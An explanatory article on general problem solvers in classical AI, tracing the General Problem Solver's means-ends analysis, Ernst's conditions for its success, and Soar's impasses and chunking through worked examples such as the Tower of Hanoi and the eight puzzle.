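# General problem solvers in classical AI, from the General Problem Solver to automated planners

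## A general solver and a separate problem statement

General problem solving, in classical artificial intelligence, means writing one program that can solve many problems by taking each problem as input. A user describes a situation, the steps or constraints that apply in it, and a goal, all in a formal language. The program applies the same procedure to every description. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1950s. The best-known early one is the General Problem Solver, or GPS, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Present-day programs of this kind include theorem provers, solvers for logical formulas and scheduling constraints, and planners, which return sequences of actions.

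A *goal-parameterized solver* is a program that takes its goal as an input and works toward a different goal when that input changes. For example, suppose a delivery robot is in one room of an office building and three parcels are in other rooms. A person writes a description of this situation and of the robot's possible actions, which are moving to a neighbouring room, picking up a parcel and putting one down. Given this description and the goal "parcel 1 is in room G", a planner returns a list of actions for fetching the parcel and carrying it to G. If the person changes the goal to "all three parcels are in room A", the same planner returns a different list without any change to its code.

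A route finder also takes a kind of goal as input, since the user gives it a start and a destination, but its code represents only places and the roads between them. Users can't describe parcels to it, so planning parcel deliveries would require new code. The difference between such a program and a general solver is one of degree, and depends on how much of the problem is in the input rather than the program. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth set a high standard, saying that an agent programmed for a fixed goal would not be intelligent because it would not adapt when its goals changed.

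### Specification, engine and guidance

A general solver's work can be divided into three parts. The *problem specification* formally describes the start, the permitted steps or constraints, and the goal. The *engine* is the fixed search or inference procedure. *Guidance* is whatever makes the engine try some options before others or skip some, such as a rule of thumb, an estimate of the distance left to the goal, a lesson recorded from an earlier failure, or a tuned setting. A rule or estimate that directs search is called a *heuristic*.

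Separating the solver from the problem statement raises the questions of how wide a range of problems one solver can handle and where its search guidance comes from. The guidance can be written into the problem statement, built into the solver, or computed by the solver. A solver that handles a hundred kinds of problem only after an expert has written search advice for each is general in a much weaker sense than one that needs only a description of the problem.

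### States, operators and the size of the search

Many of these engines search through *states*. A state contains all the information needed to predict what an action will do and to check whether the goal has been met. An *operator*, usually called an action in planning, turns one state into another. *State Spaces* (2023), a section of the newer edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, lists the parts of this kind of search problem: a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the result of each action, a test that is true only of goal states, and a standard for how good a solution must be. The formulation assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that the agent always knows which state it is in.

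Whoever writes the specification also decides what to leave out. In Poole and Mackworth's version of the delivery robot, a state includes the positions of the robot and the parcels but not the battery level or whether a parcel is fragile. Leaving these details out assumes that they do not matter, and the engine cannot correct that assumption if it is wrong.

Another of their examples is a grid game in which a player collects four coins and burns one unit of fuel per step from a tank of 20. A state consists of the player's two coordinates, the fuel level, and a true-or-false value for each coin. A 10-by-10 grid therefore has 100 × 21 × 16 = 33,600 combinations. Each additional coin doubles that number but adds only about a line to the description, so a game with 20 coins would have about 2.2 billion combinations.

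To search, an engine applies every available operator to the start state, then does the same to each result, and so on. This produces a *search tree* with the start state at its root. The *branching factor* is the number of choices at each point in the tree, and the *depth* is the number of steps from the root. If the branching factor is *b* everywhere, the tree contains *b*ᵈ sequences of *d* steps.

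A problem with 10 choices at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. A machine a thousand times faster would need a little over three years, but it would need about 3,200 years for a problem with 23 steps.

(The tree does exaggerate somewhat, because different sequences often lead to the same state. In the coin game, four moves per step for 20 steps give about 1.1 trillion sequences, but there are at most 33,600 states for them to reach. An engine that stores every state it has met can skip the repeats, at a price in memory.)

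Guiding a search shortens it far more than faster hardware does. Suppose a heuristic leaves three plausible choices at each step instead of 10. Twenty steps then give about 3.5 billion sequences, which take three and a half seconds to search. But at 40 steps, the same three choices give 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sequences, which take nearly 400 years. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) concluded that building selectivity into a search usually only postpones the exponential explosion, except in unusually well-structured problems, where it can avoid it.

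In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey submitted in October 1960, Marvin Minsky observed that any well-defined problem is in one sense trivial, because a program that can check a proposed solution can try every candidate until one passes. For any serious problem, this takes far too long. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search at some 10⁴⁰ for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess, and reckoned that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would be too slow for chess. He concluded that "we must use whatever we know in advance to guide the trial generator".

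Minsky also saw that a program that can tell which of two attempts is better gains nothing over exhaustive search unless it can also pick new attempts that resemble the good ones. Even that may fail on hard problems, because most small changes leave the score unchanged, and the program is stuck on a plateau with no sign of which way to go.

### What an engine can guarantee

An engine is *sound* if every answer it returns is correct, meaning that its plans reach the goal and its proofs are valid. It is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. An engine that stops after a fixed amount of computation can be sound, but it is not complete. A heuristic that discards options can also make an engine incomplete, because it may discard the only path to a solution. In a finite space, a heuristic that only reorders the options does not affect completeness.

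Researchers have disagreed about how much completeness matters. Minsky accepted heuristics that caused occasional failures if they improved performance overall. But according to Newell and Simon, people who built theorem provers resisted heuristics that nobody could prove complete, and relented only after rapidly growing search trees had repeatedly and severely hampered their programs.

Complexity theory helps show how efficient any engine can be. It classifies problems by how the time or memory needed by the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the usual measure takes the worst input of each size. The central example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the whole formula true.

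SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the input) and that every other problem with this property translates quickly into SAT. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for all of them. An algorithm can solve a *PSPACE-complete* problem with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time, and every other problem solvable within such a memory limit translates quickly into it. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in the standard planning languages.

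A *semi-decidable* problem is worse because no procedure is sure to halt when the answer is no, although some procedure will eventually answer "yes" whenever the answer is yes. The standard example is validity in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". A program can list the valid formulas one after another, so any valid formula will eventually appear. If a formula is invalid, however, "we might never find this fact out", as the encyclopedia's *Computability and Complexity* puts it.

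The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, holds that even a restricted form of SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved this hypothesis, and published the manuscript with a formalization in the proof-checking language Lean. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that such a disproof would not make P equal to NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. These classes describe worst cases, so a particular SAT formula with a million variables may be easy.

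### Generators and tests

Newell and Simon defined a problem in a way that fits nearly every program of this type. Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. They presented this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, which asks how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. A person can recognise a solution without knowing how to produce one. In chess, for instance, a program can easily recognise checkmate and list legal moves, but nobody knew how to write a generator that produced only winning moves.

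They also proposed the *heuristic search hypothesis*: a system that works with symbols solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until it produces a solution. They called this an empirical generalization from 20 years of programs. Intelligent search requires some pattern in the space and a generator that can respond to it, because no generator can do better than chance if solutions are scattered at random.

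Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation *AX* + *B* = *CX* + *D*. A poor generator would produce numbers for *X* and test each. A better one makes only changes that preserve the solution and bring the equation closer to the form "*X* = something". It subtracts *CX* from both sides, then subtracts *B*, then divides by *A* − *C*. The branching factor is one, so there is hardly any search. Newell and Simon correctly explained that the guiding information came from the generator, but somebody had to write the rules of algebra and a comparison with the desired form into it, which is harder to do for most problems than for linear equations.

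How much guidance an engine can calculate depends partly on how the specification describes states. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, note that a search program that treats each state as indivisible needs good domain-specific heuristics, meaning heuristics written or learned for one family of problems. If the specification breaks a state into parts, such as the position of each parcel, an engine can calculate some guidance by comparing those parts with the goal.

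The choice of description can even remove most of the search. Newell and Simon give the example of a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off, and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A solver that places dominoes one by one faces an enormous search. If the description includes colour, the answer is almost immediate, because each domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners have the same colour, so no covering exists. A person who includes colour in the problem statement has therefore guided the solver, even though the two are formally separate.

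### The Advice Taker and the Logic Theorist

The separation of problem from program has two roots, one of them in logic. John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker in his paper "Programs with Common Sense", presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In a progress report from MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in "declarative, as well as imperative, sentences", that is, with statements of fact as well as orders. In McCarthy's example, the user states that he is at his desk at home, that his car is also at home, that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that he wants to be at the airport. The program is to deduce from these sentences that he should walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

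In this design, the engine draws inferences, and the program's behaviour is changed by adding a sentence instead of rewriting code. The design was a proposal, not a working system. Deduction still requires search, because even a handful of sentences has infinitely many consequences, and only a few of them help plan the trip to the airport.

The other root is heuristic search, and its first product was the Logic Theorist, the immediate forerunner of GPS. Newell, Shaw and Simon built it to prove theorems of propositional logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Simon (1997), in his memoir *Allen Newell*, dates a hand simulation to December 1955 and a running program to the summer of 1956. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, dates the first machine proofs somewhat later, to late 1956 and early 1957. In the 1957 runs, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems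 in the second chapter of *Principia*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was more elegant than the published one.

The program worked mainly backwards, from the theorem towards the axioms. It could substitute expressions for variables, replace part of a formula with an equivalent, or look for an earlier result from which the goal would follow. Its proof of (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, for example, starts from the axiom (*A* ∨ *A*) → *A*, substitutes ¬*p* for *A*, and rewrites ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* as *p* → ¬*p*. The program could use each theorem it proved in later proofs.

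Shrager has since rerun the program using a version of the code that RAND published in 1963. With a limit of 20,000 machine cycles per theorem, it proved 16 of the 23 theorems it attempted. One of the seven failures was ¬(*p* ∧ ¬*p*), the law of contradiction, which a two-row truth table can verify. So the Logic Theorist was far from complete in practice, even in a branch of logic where a mechanical method can decide every formula.

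In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Hao Wang (1960) reported that a more systematic procedure, built around the structure of logic, proved 220 propositional theorems in three minutes on an IBM 704. It was much better for proving theorems than Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, though the comparison is a little unfair because they wanted to model how people solve problems.

The Logic Theorist was also general only in a narrow sense. A user could give it a new theorem to prove, but its methods for transforming formulas were built into the program, and it could only do logic. GPS took its operators as input too. Simon recounts that the input also included information about which operators were relevant to reducing which differences.

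## Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

GPS solves problems by *means-ends analysis*. It compares the current object with the desired one and picks out a difference between them. It then looks for an operator that reduces that kind of difference in its *table of connections*, which lists which operators reduce which differences. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal, which GPS handles the same way.

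Take the delivery robot again, with the robot in room A, a parcel in room C and the goal of having the parcel in room G. The difference is the parcel's location, and carrying it is the operator that changes parcel locations. But the robot can only carry a parcel from the room it is in, so there is a second difference, between the robot's location and the parcel's. Moving reduces that one, so the robot first goes to C. The reasoning runs backwards from what is missing, and operators that have nothing to do with the difference never come up. (The STRIPS planner later took over the same method.)

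Newell, Shaw and Simon developed the first version of GPS in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes only the program's highest level of organization. The fullest description of how the program worked internally is a manual, *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963). By then the program had been through several versions. GPS-1 ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer and rapidly outgrew its 4,096 words of storage. Its successors ran on IBM machines with about 32,000 words, of which at most 16,000 were working space. One goal took up 100 to 150 words, so little more than a hundred goals could fit at once. GPS-2-2 moved goals to auxiliary storage when space ran short.

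### Three kinds of goal

Everything GPS does is an attempt at a goal of one of three types, and each type has its own method.

- **Transform A into B.** GPS matches the two objects. If it finds no difference, it has attained the goal. Otherwise it sets up a goal to reduce the difference it found. If that succeeds and yields a new object A′, it sets up another goal, to transform A′ into B.
- **Reduce difference D between A and B.** GPS looks up D in the table of connections, takes the next operator listed there that it has not tried, and sets up a goal to apply that operator to A.
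- **Apply operator Q to A.** GPS matches A against the conditions for using Q. If they fit, it produces the new object. If they don't, it sets up a goal to reduce the mismatch, then tries Q again on the result.

The methods call one another, so a single top-level transform goal grows into a tree of subgoals. The record of each goal includes what GPS has already tried, so a second attempt does something different. Retrying a goal that GPS has already attained can lead to an alternative solution.

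The user also ranks the differences by difficulty. GPS uses this *difference ordering* to deal with hard differences before easy ones, since fixing a hard one tends to disturb the easy ones. It can also use the ordering to reject a subgoal that would involve a harder difference than the one it has been working on, because pursuing that subgoal would probably make the problem worse.

Several other tests prune the tree. GPS checks whether each new goal matches one already in memory, and whether each new object matches one it has already derived. Without these checks, it could immediately get stuck in a loop on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In this puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If two cannibals cross first, the boat is on the wrong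 bank for the others, and the obvious way to reduce that difference is to row it back. If the same two cannibals row it back, the puzzle returns to its starting position, with the same difference to reduce and the same operator listed for reducing it.

GPS also filters operators before setting up goals to apply them, and it limits the depth of the tree and the total computation. These tests make it incomplete, because some solutions require solving a subgoal that looks harder.

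### A logic problem in ten goals

Newell traces GPS-2-2 through a small problem in propositional logic, which is to turn *R* ∧ (¬*P* → *Q*) into (*Q* ∨ *P*) ∧ *R* using a supplied list of rules for rewriting formulas.

Goal 1 is to transform the first formula into the second. GPS first compares the formulas as wholes. Both are "and" statements, neither is negated, and each contains *P*, *Q* and *R* once. But *R* is on the left in one and on the right in the other, so they differ in position. GPS then checks whether it has an *immediate operator* for this, meaning a step that removes a difference directly, such as deleting a double negation. It doesn't, so it sets up Goal 2, to reduce the difference in position.

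The table of connections lists the rule for swapping the two sides of a formula under "position". The rule has two forms. GPS rejects the first, *A* ∨ *B* ⇒ *B* ∨ *A*, because the formula's main connective is "and". The second, *A* ∧ *B* ⇒ *B* ∧ *A*, passes, and Goal 3 is to apply it. GPS matches the formula against *A* ∧ *B* and finds two mismatches, each between a variable in the rule and an expression in the formula. Substitution is an immediate operator for these, so GPS replaces *A* with *R* and *B* with ¬*P* → *Q*. The result is (¬*P* → *Q*) ∧ *R*, which is not among the formulas already derived. GPS has now attained Goals 3 and 2.

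Goal 4 is to transform this new formula into the target. The two formulas now match at the top level, so GPS compares their left-hand parts, where one has "implies" and the other has "or". Goal 5 is to reduce this difference in connective. GPS now uses the difference ordering for the first time. The new difference, which affects only part of the formula, ranks as smaller than the earlier one, which affected all of it, so GPS proceeds. It finds the rule *A* → *B* ⇒ ¬*A* ∨ *B* in the table. Applying the rule (Goal 6) and removing the double negation gives (*P* ∨ *Q*) ∧ *R*.

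Goal 7 is to transform the new expression into the target, from which it differs only in the order of *P* and *Q*. Goal 8 is to reduce that difference. For Goal 9, GPS applies the form of the swapping rule that it had rejected at the start, which now fits. For Goal 10, it compares the result with the target and finds them identical, so it has also attained Goals 7, 4 and 1.

The program applied three rules, and all three were right. This is impressive in that an engine without a table of connections would have had to try every rule on every part of the formula. But the problem is easy for this method. Newell points out that every operator worked right away, GPS never rejected a goal, and no new goal or formula duplicated an old one. The trace shows how the parts fit together, but it is little evidence of how well GPS performs when its first choice is wrong.

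### What the users supplied

GPS-2-2 has a domain-independent core and a separate *task environment* for each domain. The core takes up about 4,700 words of storage and contains the three methods, the routines that create and compare goals, and the general machinery for matching. In the logic example, it worked out which differences were present, which rule to try, what to substitute for *A* and *B*, and when to stop.

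The logic environment takes up another 2,100 words, and the environment for missionaries and cannibals 900. Only these two environments were complete in this version. An environment includes the operators, which are part of the problem, but it also includes the list of possible differences, the routine that compares two objects to find them, the table of connections, the difference ordering, the immediate operators and the filters. According to Newell's instructions, adding a new environment requires about eighteen such lists and routines.

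The person who wrote the environment had already decided that position and connective were the features worth comparing, that swapping corrects a fault in position, and that a fault in the whole formula matters more than one in a part. The search in the trace is short because of those decisions. The engine combined them correctly for a formula the person had not seen, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than the name "General Problem Solver" suggests.

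Much of the environment was also program code. Routines took up about 900 of the 2,100 words for logic and 600 of the 900 for missionaries and cannibals. Rules of logic could be written as patterns showing an expression's form before and after the rule was applied. Boat crossings did not fit this format conveniently, so the environment included a routine to carry them out. GPS-2-2 could therefore take different goals as input within logic, but a new domain usually required new programming.

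### From three kinds of task to eleven

George Ernst set out to change this in his thesis at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which he finished in 1966. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) presented the main results, and a book, *GPS* (1969), gave a longer account.

Ernst and Newell kept the problem-solving methods as they were and widened only the representation, meaning the kinds of object, operator and goal that a user could describe. If they had also changed the methods, they could not have told whether a new success came from better search or from a better way of stating the problem. This design was unusual, because most work on problem solvers tried to make them solve harder problems. Earlier versions of GPS had worked on three kinds of task, and the new one worked on eleven.

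The old format for goals was one of the obstacles. The user can write down the exact formula to be reached in the logic problem, but not in symbolic integration, where the program is supposed to find it. There the user can only specify that the final expression must contain no integral sign. The new GPS therefore accepted a description of the desired object instead of the object itself. It also accepted operators stated as a set of tests and changes, which suited boat crossings and similar moves much better than patterns did.

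| Task | Problem | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Get all six people across the river | Solved, after going round a loop |
| Symbolic integration | Find the integrals of simple expressions | Solved |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Solved without a mistake |
| Predicate calculus | Prove a theorem of first-order logic | Proved |
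| Father and sons | Get a 200-pound father and two 100-pound sons across a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds | Solved |
| Monkey and bananas | Get a monkey to bananas that it can reach only from a box | Solved |
| Three coins | Make three coins show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two coins each time | Solved |
| Parsing | Find the grammatical structure of a sentence | Solved |
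| Bridges of Königsberg | Cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once | No solution exists, and GPS could not detect this |
| Water jugs | Get exactly two gallons into a five-gallon jug, using an eight-gallon jug, a tap and a drain | Solved by stumbling on the answer |
| Letter series | Continue a sequence of letters | Solved |

These are small problems, and solving one instance of a puzzle or proving one theorem doesn't make GPS useful across a whole field. But the variety of tasks was new, and nobody had to rewrite the engine to switch between them.

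Three of the results say the most about the method. The Tower of Hanoi suits it perfectly, for reasons that Ernst later worked out.

Means-ends analysis is poorly suited to the water jug problem. The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which has room for only three more gallons. That leaves two gallons in the small jug. Suppose GPS measures progress in the natural way, by how far the small jug is from containing two gallons. The jug holds 0, 5, 0, 5 and finally 2 gallons, so its distance from the goal is 2, 3, 2, 3 and finally 0. Just before the last step, the small jug is further from the goal than when it was empty. The difference gives no sign that a solution is near, so a program relying on it can only try moves until it happens to reach the solution.

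The Königsberg bridges are beyond the method for another reason. Euler showed in the eighteenth century that the walk is impossible by counting the bridges at each piece of land. Except at the start and the end, a walker who arrives over one bridge must leave over another, so at most two pieces of land can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did. GPS could describe positions and crossings, and try one route after another. It had no way to state a fact about all routes at once, let alone prove it. (With only seven bridges, an engine that searched every route systematically could at least have reported failure. It would still not have found Euler's reason.)

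With the wider representation, GPS could no longer solve many of the logic problems that GPS-2-2 had solved. GPS-2-2 had a special routine for comparing logical formulas, which could examine a whole formula and detect that it had too many occurrences of some letter, or that its letters were in the wrong places. The routine was specific to logic, and the core could use it without information about how it worked. The new version had to handle differences for all eleven tasks in one common form, so Ernst and Newell had to use simpler ones. They kept the methods fixed, but how well the methods worked depended on the available differences, and some of the best differences had relied on code written for one domain.

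### When means-ends analysis is sure to work

Ernst then asked what a problem must be like for GPS to succeed on it. Ernst (1969), in *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, gave an answer that depends on how the differences and operators fit together. In outline, GPS is sure to succeed if someone can rank the differences from hardest to easiest so that three things hold:

1. For every difference there is an operator that removes it.
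2. The operators for an easier difference leave all the harder ones alone.
3. GPS can meet the conditions for using an operator by removing only differences that are easier than the one the operator is for.

The second condition gives the table of connections a triangular shape. With three differences, it looks like this:

| | Operators for the hard difference | Operators for the middle difference | Operators for the easy difference |
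|---|---|---|---|
| Hard difference | Remove it | No effect | No effect |
| Middle difference | May change it | Remove it | No effect |
| Easy difference | May change it | May change it | Remove it |

A short induction shows why this works. Suppose GPS can remove any combination of the *k* easiest differences, and now faces the next hardest one as well. It picks an operator that removes the hard difference. By the third condition, making that operator applicable involves only the *k* easier differences, which GPS can handle. Applying the operator may reintroduce some of the easier differences, but GPS can remove those too, and by the second condition, removing them can't bring the hard one back. So GPS can handle *k* + 1 differences, and by the same argument, all of them.

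In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk can have one difference, that it is on the wrong peg, with larger disks ranked as harder. Moving a disk changes only that disk's position, so the second condition holds. A disk can move only if no smaller disk is on top of it or on its destination peg. The positions of larger disks never matter, so the third condition also holds.

Suppose three disks are on peg A and belong on peg C. The hardest difference is the position of disk 3, the largest. Moving it to C requires disks 1 and 2 to be on B. The harder part of that subgoal is moving disk 2, which requires disk 1 to be on C. So GPS moves disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B, disk 1 to B, and then disk 3 to C, where it stays. Disk 2 must move next, but disk 1 is on top of it, so GPS moves disk 1 to A, disk 2 to C, and disk 1 to C. The solution takes seven moves, which is the minimum.

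The same ordering works for any number of disks. Ten disks can be in 59,049 different arrangements, and the shortest solution has 1,023 moves, but a program following this ordering never makes a wrong move. Reversing the ordering, so that the smallest disk counts as the hardest, makes the guidance useless, even though the rules of the puzzle, the operators and the engine are unchanged. GPS would put disk 1 on C first, then have to take it off to make room for disk 2.

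Ernst's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. GPS solved missionaries and cannibals, where no such ordering exists if the differences are the obvious ones: the number of missionaries on the far bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. Under the second condition, the operators for the easiest difference must change nothing else. But the boat can't cross empty, so every crossing changes the boat's side and at least one of the other two differences. The solution also has to go backwards at one point, when a missionary and a cannibal must both return to the starting bank on the sixth of the shortest solution's eleven crossings.

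### Finding good differences

Good differences are hard to find because they depend on what the operators leave *unchanged*, while the features that first come to mind usually describe how close an object looks to the goal. For the water jugs, that feature is the amount of water in the small jug. For the Tower of Hanoi, it might be the number of disks on the goal peg. Moving any disk onto or off that peg changes this number, so it can't separate hard steps from easy ones.

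In some problems no feature of this kind works for single moves. On a Rubik's cube, the obvious differences are the pieces that are out of place. Two diagonally opposite corners together touch all six faces, so once both are in place, turning any face disturbs one of them. People who solve the cube get round this by memorising sequences of turns that disturb several pieces and then put most of them back. Such a sequence can act as a single operator that changes only a few pieces, but somebody has to discover it first.

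Ernst's conditions suggested a way to automate part of this work, because they concern only the differences and operators, and a program can check them before it attempts any problem. Banerji and Ernst (1977) built on this idea in *A Theory for the Complete Mechanization of a GPS-Type Problem Solver*, aiming for the user to supply only the problem and for a program to derive the differences, their ordering and the table of connections from the description of the operators.

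In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a program can take a candidate feature, such as the peg that disk 2 is on, and check which operators can alter it. Only moves of disk 2 can, and the same check on the other disks shows that each has its own operators. The conditions on those operators then give the ordering, since moves of disk 3 depend on where disks 1 and 2 are, but moves of those smaller disks never depend on where disk 3 is. The program can discard the number of disks on peg C as a feature, because moves of every disk can alter it. None of these steps requires searching for a solution. Ernst and Goldstein (1982) later pursued the same aim for whole classes of strategies in *Mechanical discovery of classes of problem-solving strategies*.

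When differences are found this way, the program calculates its guidance from the problem specification, and nobody has to write it. That is a considerable advance on GPS-2-2, but it still depends on the specification. The program can test only features that it can build from the vocabulary the user chose. A description that recorded how many disks were on each peg, but not which ones, would contain no good differences. For missionaries and cannibals, a program that tested the three obvious differences would also correctly report that no ordering of them satisfies the conditions, leaving GPS with only the imperfect differences it had before.

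## Subgoals and learned rules in Soar

GPS took operators in the order in which its table of connections listed them. If the table listed several for the same difference, GPS could not work out which was best. Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell developed from 1982 on, treats that choice as a separate problem. It searches for a reason to prefer one operator and stores the result as a rule so that it doesn't have to repeat the search. Soar therefore produces some of its own guidance as it works, whereas people wrote nearly all the guidance in GPS.

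### The decision cycle

Soar treats every task as a search through a *problem space*, a set of states and the operators that lead from one to another. It stores all its long-term knowledge as *production rules* of the form "if these conditions hold, add this information". Its short-term store, *working memory*, contains the current goal, problem space, state and operator, along with whatever the rules have added.

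Each decision has two phases. In the first, every rule whose conditions match working memory fires. What these rules add may cause other rules to match, so the phase continues until nothing new is added. Rules can influence the choice of operator only by adding *preferences*, which mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or as better than, worse than or as good as another.

In the second phase, a fixed procedure combines the preferences. It discards rejected candidates and any that are worse than another candidate. If only one candidate remains, or if the rules have marked all the remaining ones as equally good, the procedure chooses one. Soar selects problem spaces and states in the same way. Because rules never call one another, a person can add search advice without rewriting the existing advice.

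Sometimes the preferences don't settle the matter, and Soar reaches an *impasse*. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *Soar*, distinguish four kinds:

- **Tie:** several candidates remain, and no preference separates them.
- **Conflict:** the preferences contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and B above A.
- **No change:** there is nothing new to select. This often happens because Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out.
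- **Rejection:** the rules have rejected the current choice, and no other candidate is available.

### Turning a choice into a problem

Soar responds to every impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it. The subgoal has its own problem space, state and operators, and Soar can use all its knowledge while working on it. If Soar reaches another impasse there, it creates another subgoal below the first. A subgoal ends as soon as new preferences let Soar make the decision that caused the impasse. Since any decision can lead to a subgoal, this is called *universal subgoaling*.

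In Soar, choosing an operator, carrying out a complicated operator, and judging how good a state is can each be a goal. GPS had only three built-in types of goal, which did not include choosing an operator.

Soar still has some built-in strategy, in the form of 52 general rules that it follows when it has no knowledge of the task. Under these rules, Soar tries out each candidate after a tie. If an operator doesn't apply to the current state, Soar searches for a state where it does, much as GPS would. Without these rules or others written for the task, Soar can fall into an endless series of impasses.

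### A tie in the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank cell in a three-by-three frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. Suppose Soar has to get from the first arrangement to the second:

```
Start        Goal

2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Tile 6 can move down, tile 5 left, or tile 7 right. Soar has no rule to rank these moves, so it proceeds as follows.

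1. The three moves tie, so Soar creates a subgoal to choose between them.
2. In this subgoal, the operators are evaluations of moves rather than moves. Soar selects "evaluate moving 6 down", but it has no rule that gives the answer directly. This is a no-change impasse, and it leads to a second subgoal.
3. In the second subgoal, Soar tries the move on an imagined board. A rule written by the user gives a score of 1 if a tile moves into its goal cell, −1 if it moves out of it, and 0 otherwise. Tile 6 has reached its goal cell, so the score is 1, and the second subgoal ends.
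4. Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Both take a tile out of its goal cell, so both score −1.
5. Other rules turn the scores into preferences for moving tile 6. The tie is gone, and Soar makes the move on the real board.

### How Soar learns a rule

When a subgoal ends, Soar creates a rule that summarizes it, called a *chunk*, in a process called *chunking*. During the subgoal, Soar records which rules fired, what they matched and what they added. To build the chunk, it finds the rule that produced the result and looks at what that rule matched. Anything that existed before the subgoal becomes a condition of the chunk, and Soar traces anything created during the subgoal back in the same way.

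This leaves out dead ends, because they contributed nothing to the result. (An earlier version of chunking included everything that any rule had examined in the subgoal, so false starts made the chunks too narrow.)

Soar then replaces the particular objects in the conditions with variables. Each object gets the same variable wherever it appears, and different variables must stand for different objects. In the example, the rules checked only that the tile next to the blank belonged in the blank's cell, not that its number was 6. The chunk is therefore "if Soar is evaluating a move that slides a tile into its goal cell, the score is 1". It works for any tile, wherever the other tiles are.

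The next time Soar evaluates such a move, the chunk fires in the first phase of the decision, so there is no impasse and no second subgoal. Soar also forms chunks from the outer subgoal. These rank the moves directly, which prevents the tie.

Chunking is a form of *explanation-based learning*, in which a program generalizes from a single example by working out which of its features mattered. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) gives an example from the card game hearts. A student watches a teacher play the seven of hearts and works out that it was the highest heart sure to lose the trick. The explanation doesn't depend on the score or on the other suits in the teacher's hand, so the student can drop those facts and keep a general rule. SAT solvers later learned from failed searches in a similar way, by tracing a contradiction back to the choices that caused it.

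A chunk is only as good as the knowledge used to build it. In the eight puzzle, moving a tile into its goal cell is sometimes a mistake, because the tile has to move out again to let others past. The user's scoring rule does not account for this, so the chunks do not either. Soar reaches the same decision faster with the chunks, whether or not the decision is good.

### Search methods from single rules

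In the example, Soar always made the move with the best immediate score, which is a standard search method called steepest-ascent hill climbing. Nobody had programmed that method. The user supplied a way to score states, and Soar already had rules for preferring moves with better scores.

Other knowledge leads to other methods. If Soar can recognise the goal but can't score any other state, it searches depth-first, following one path as far as possible before backing up. If it also has the information that an opponent makes every second move, it performs a minimax search, the classic method for two-player games. Newell and colleagues list some thirty methods they reproduced this way, though a few worked on only one task. Means-ends analysis, which made up much of the core of GPS, needs only one rule for the eight puzzle: prefer a move that puts a tile into its goal cell.

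The result is elegant but less surprising than it looks, because the methods are all variations on searching through states, which Soar already does. The experiments also show that the differences between the methods are small enough to write as separate rules.

### Configuring computers

Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to work out how to fit the parts of a computer order together. By about 1984, R1 had 3,300 rules. Its creator, John McDermott, teased Soar's developers into trying the same job, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). Their version, R1-Soar, covered part of the job.

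Soar started with the parts, the permitted steps and the goal, but no advice about which steps to try first. It then received two rules of advice, and later eight more. The table gives the number of decisions Soar needed for one small order.

| Advice written by people | Learning off | Learning on | Same order again, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 rules | 243 | 111 | 7 |
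| 10 rules | 150 | 90 | 7 |

Without any advice, chunking cut the work by 72% the first time Soar processed the order. Soar must therefore have reused rules it had learned earlier in the same run. But it learned 59 rules to do this, while two handwritten rules alone cut the work by 86%. The learned rules were more specific than the handwritten ones, so each covered fewer situations.

The drop to seven decisions is less impressive because Soar was repeating an order it had just completed. It had stored the outcome of every choice, so it did not need to search.

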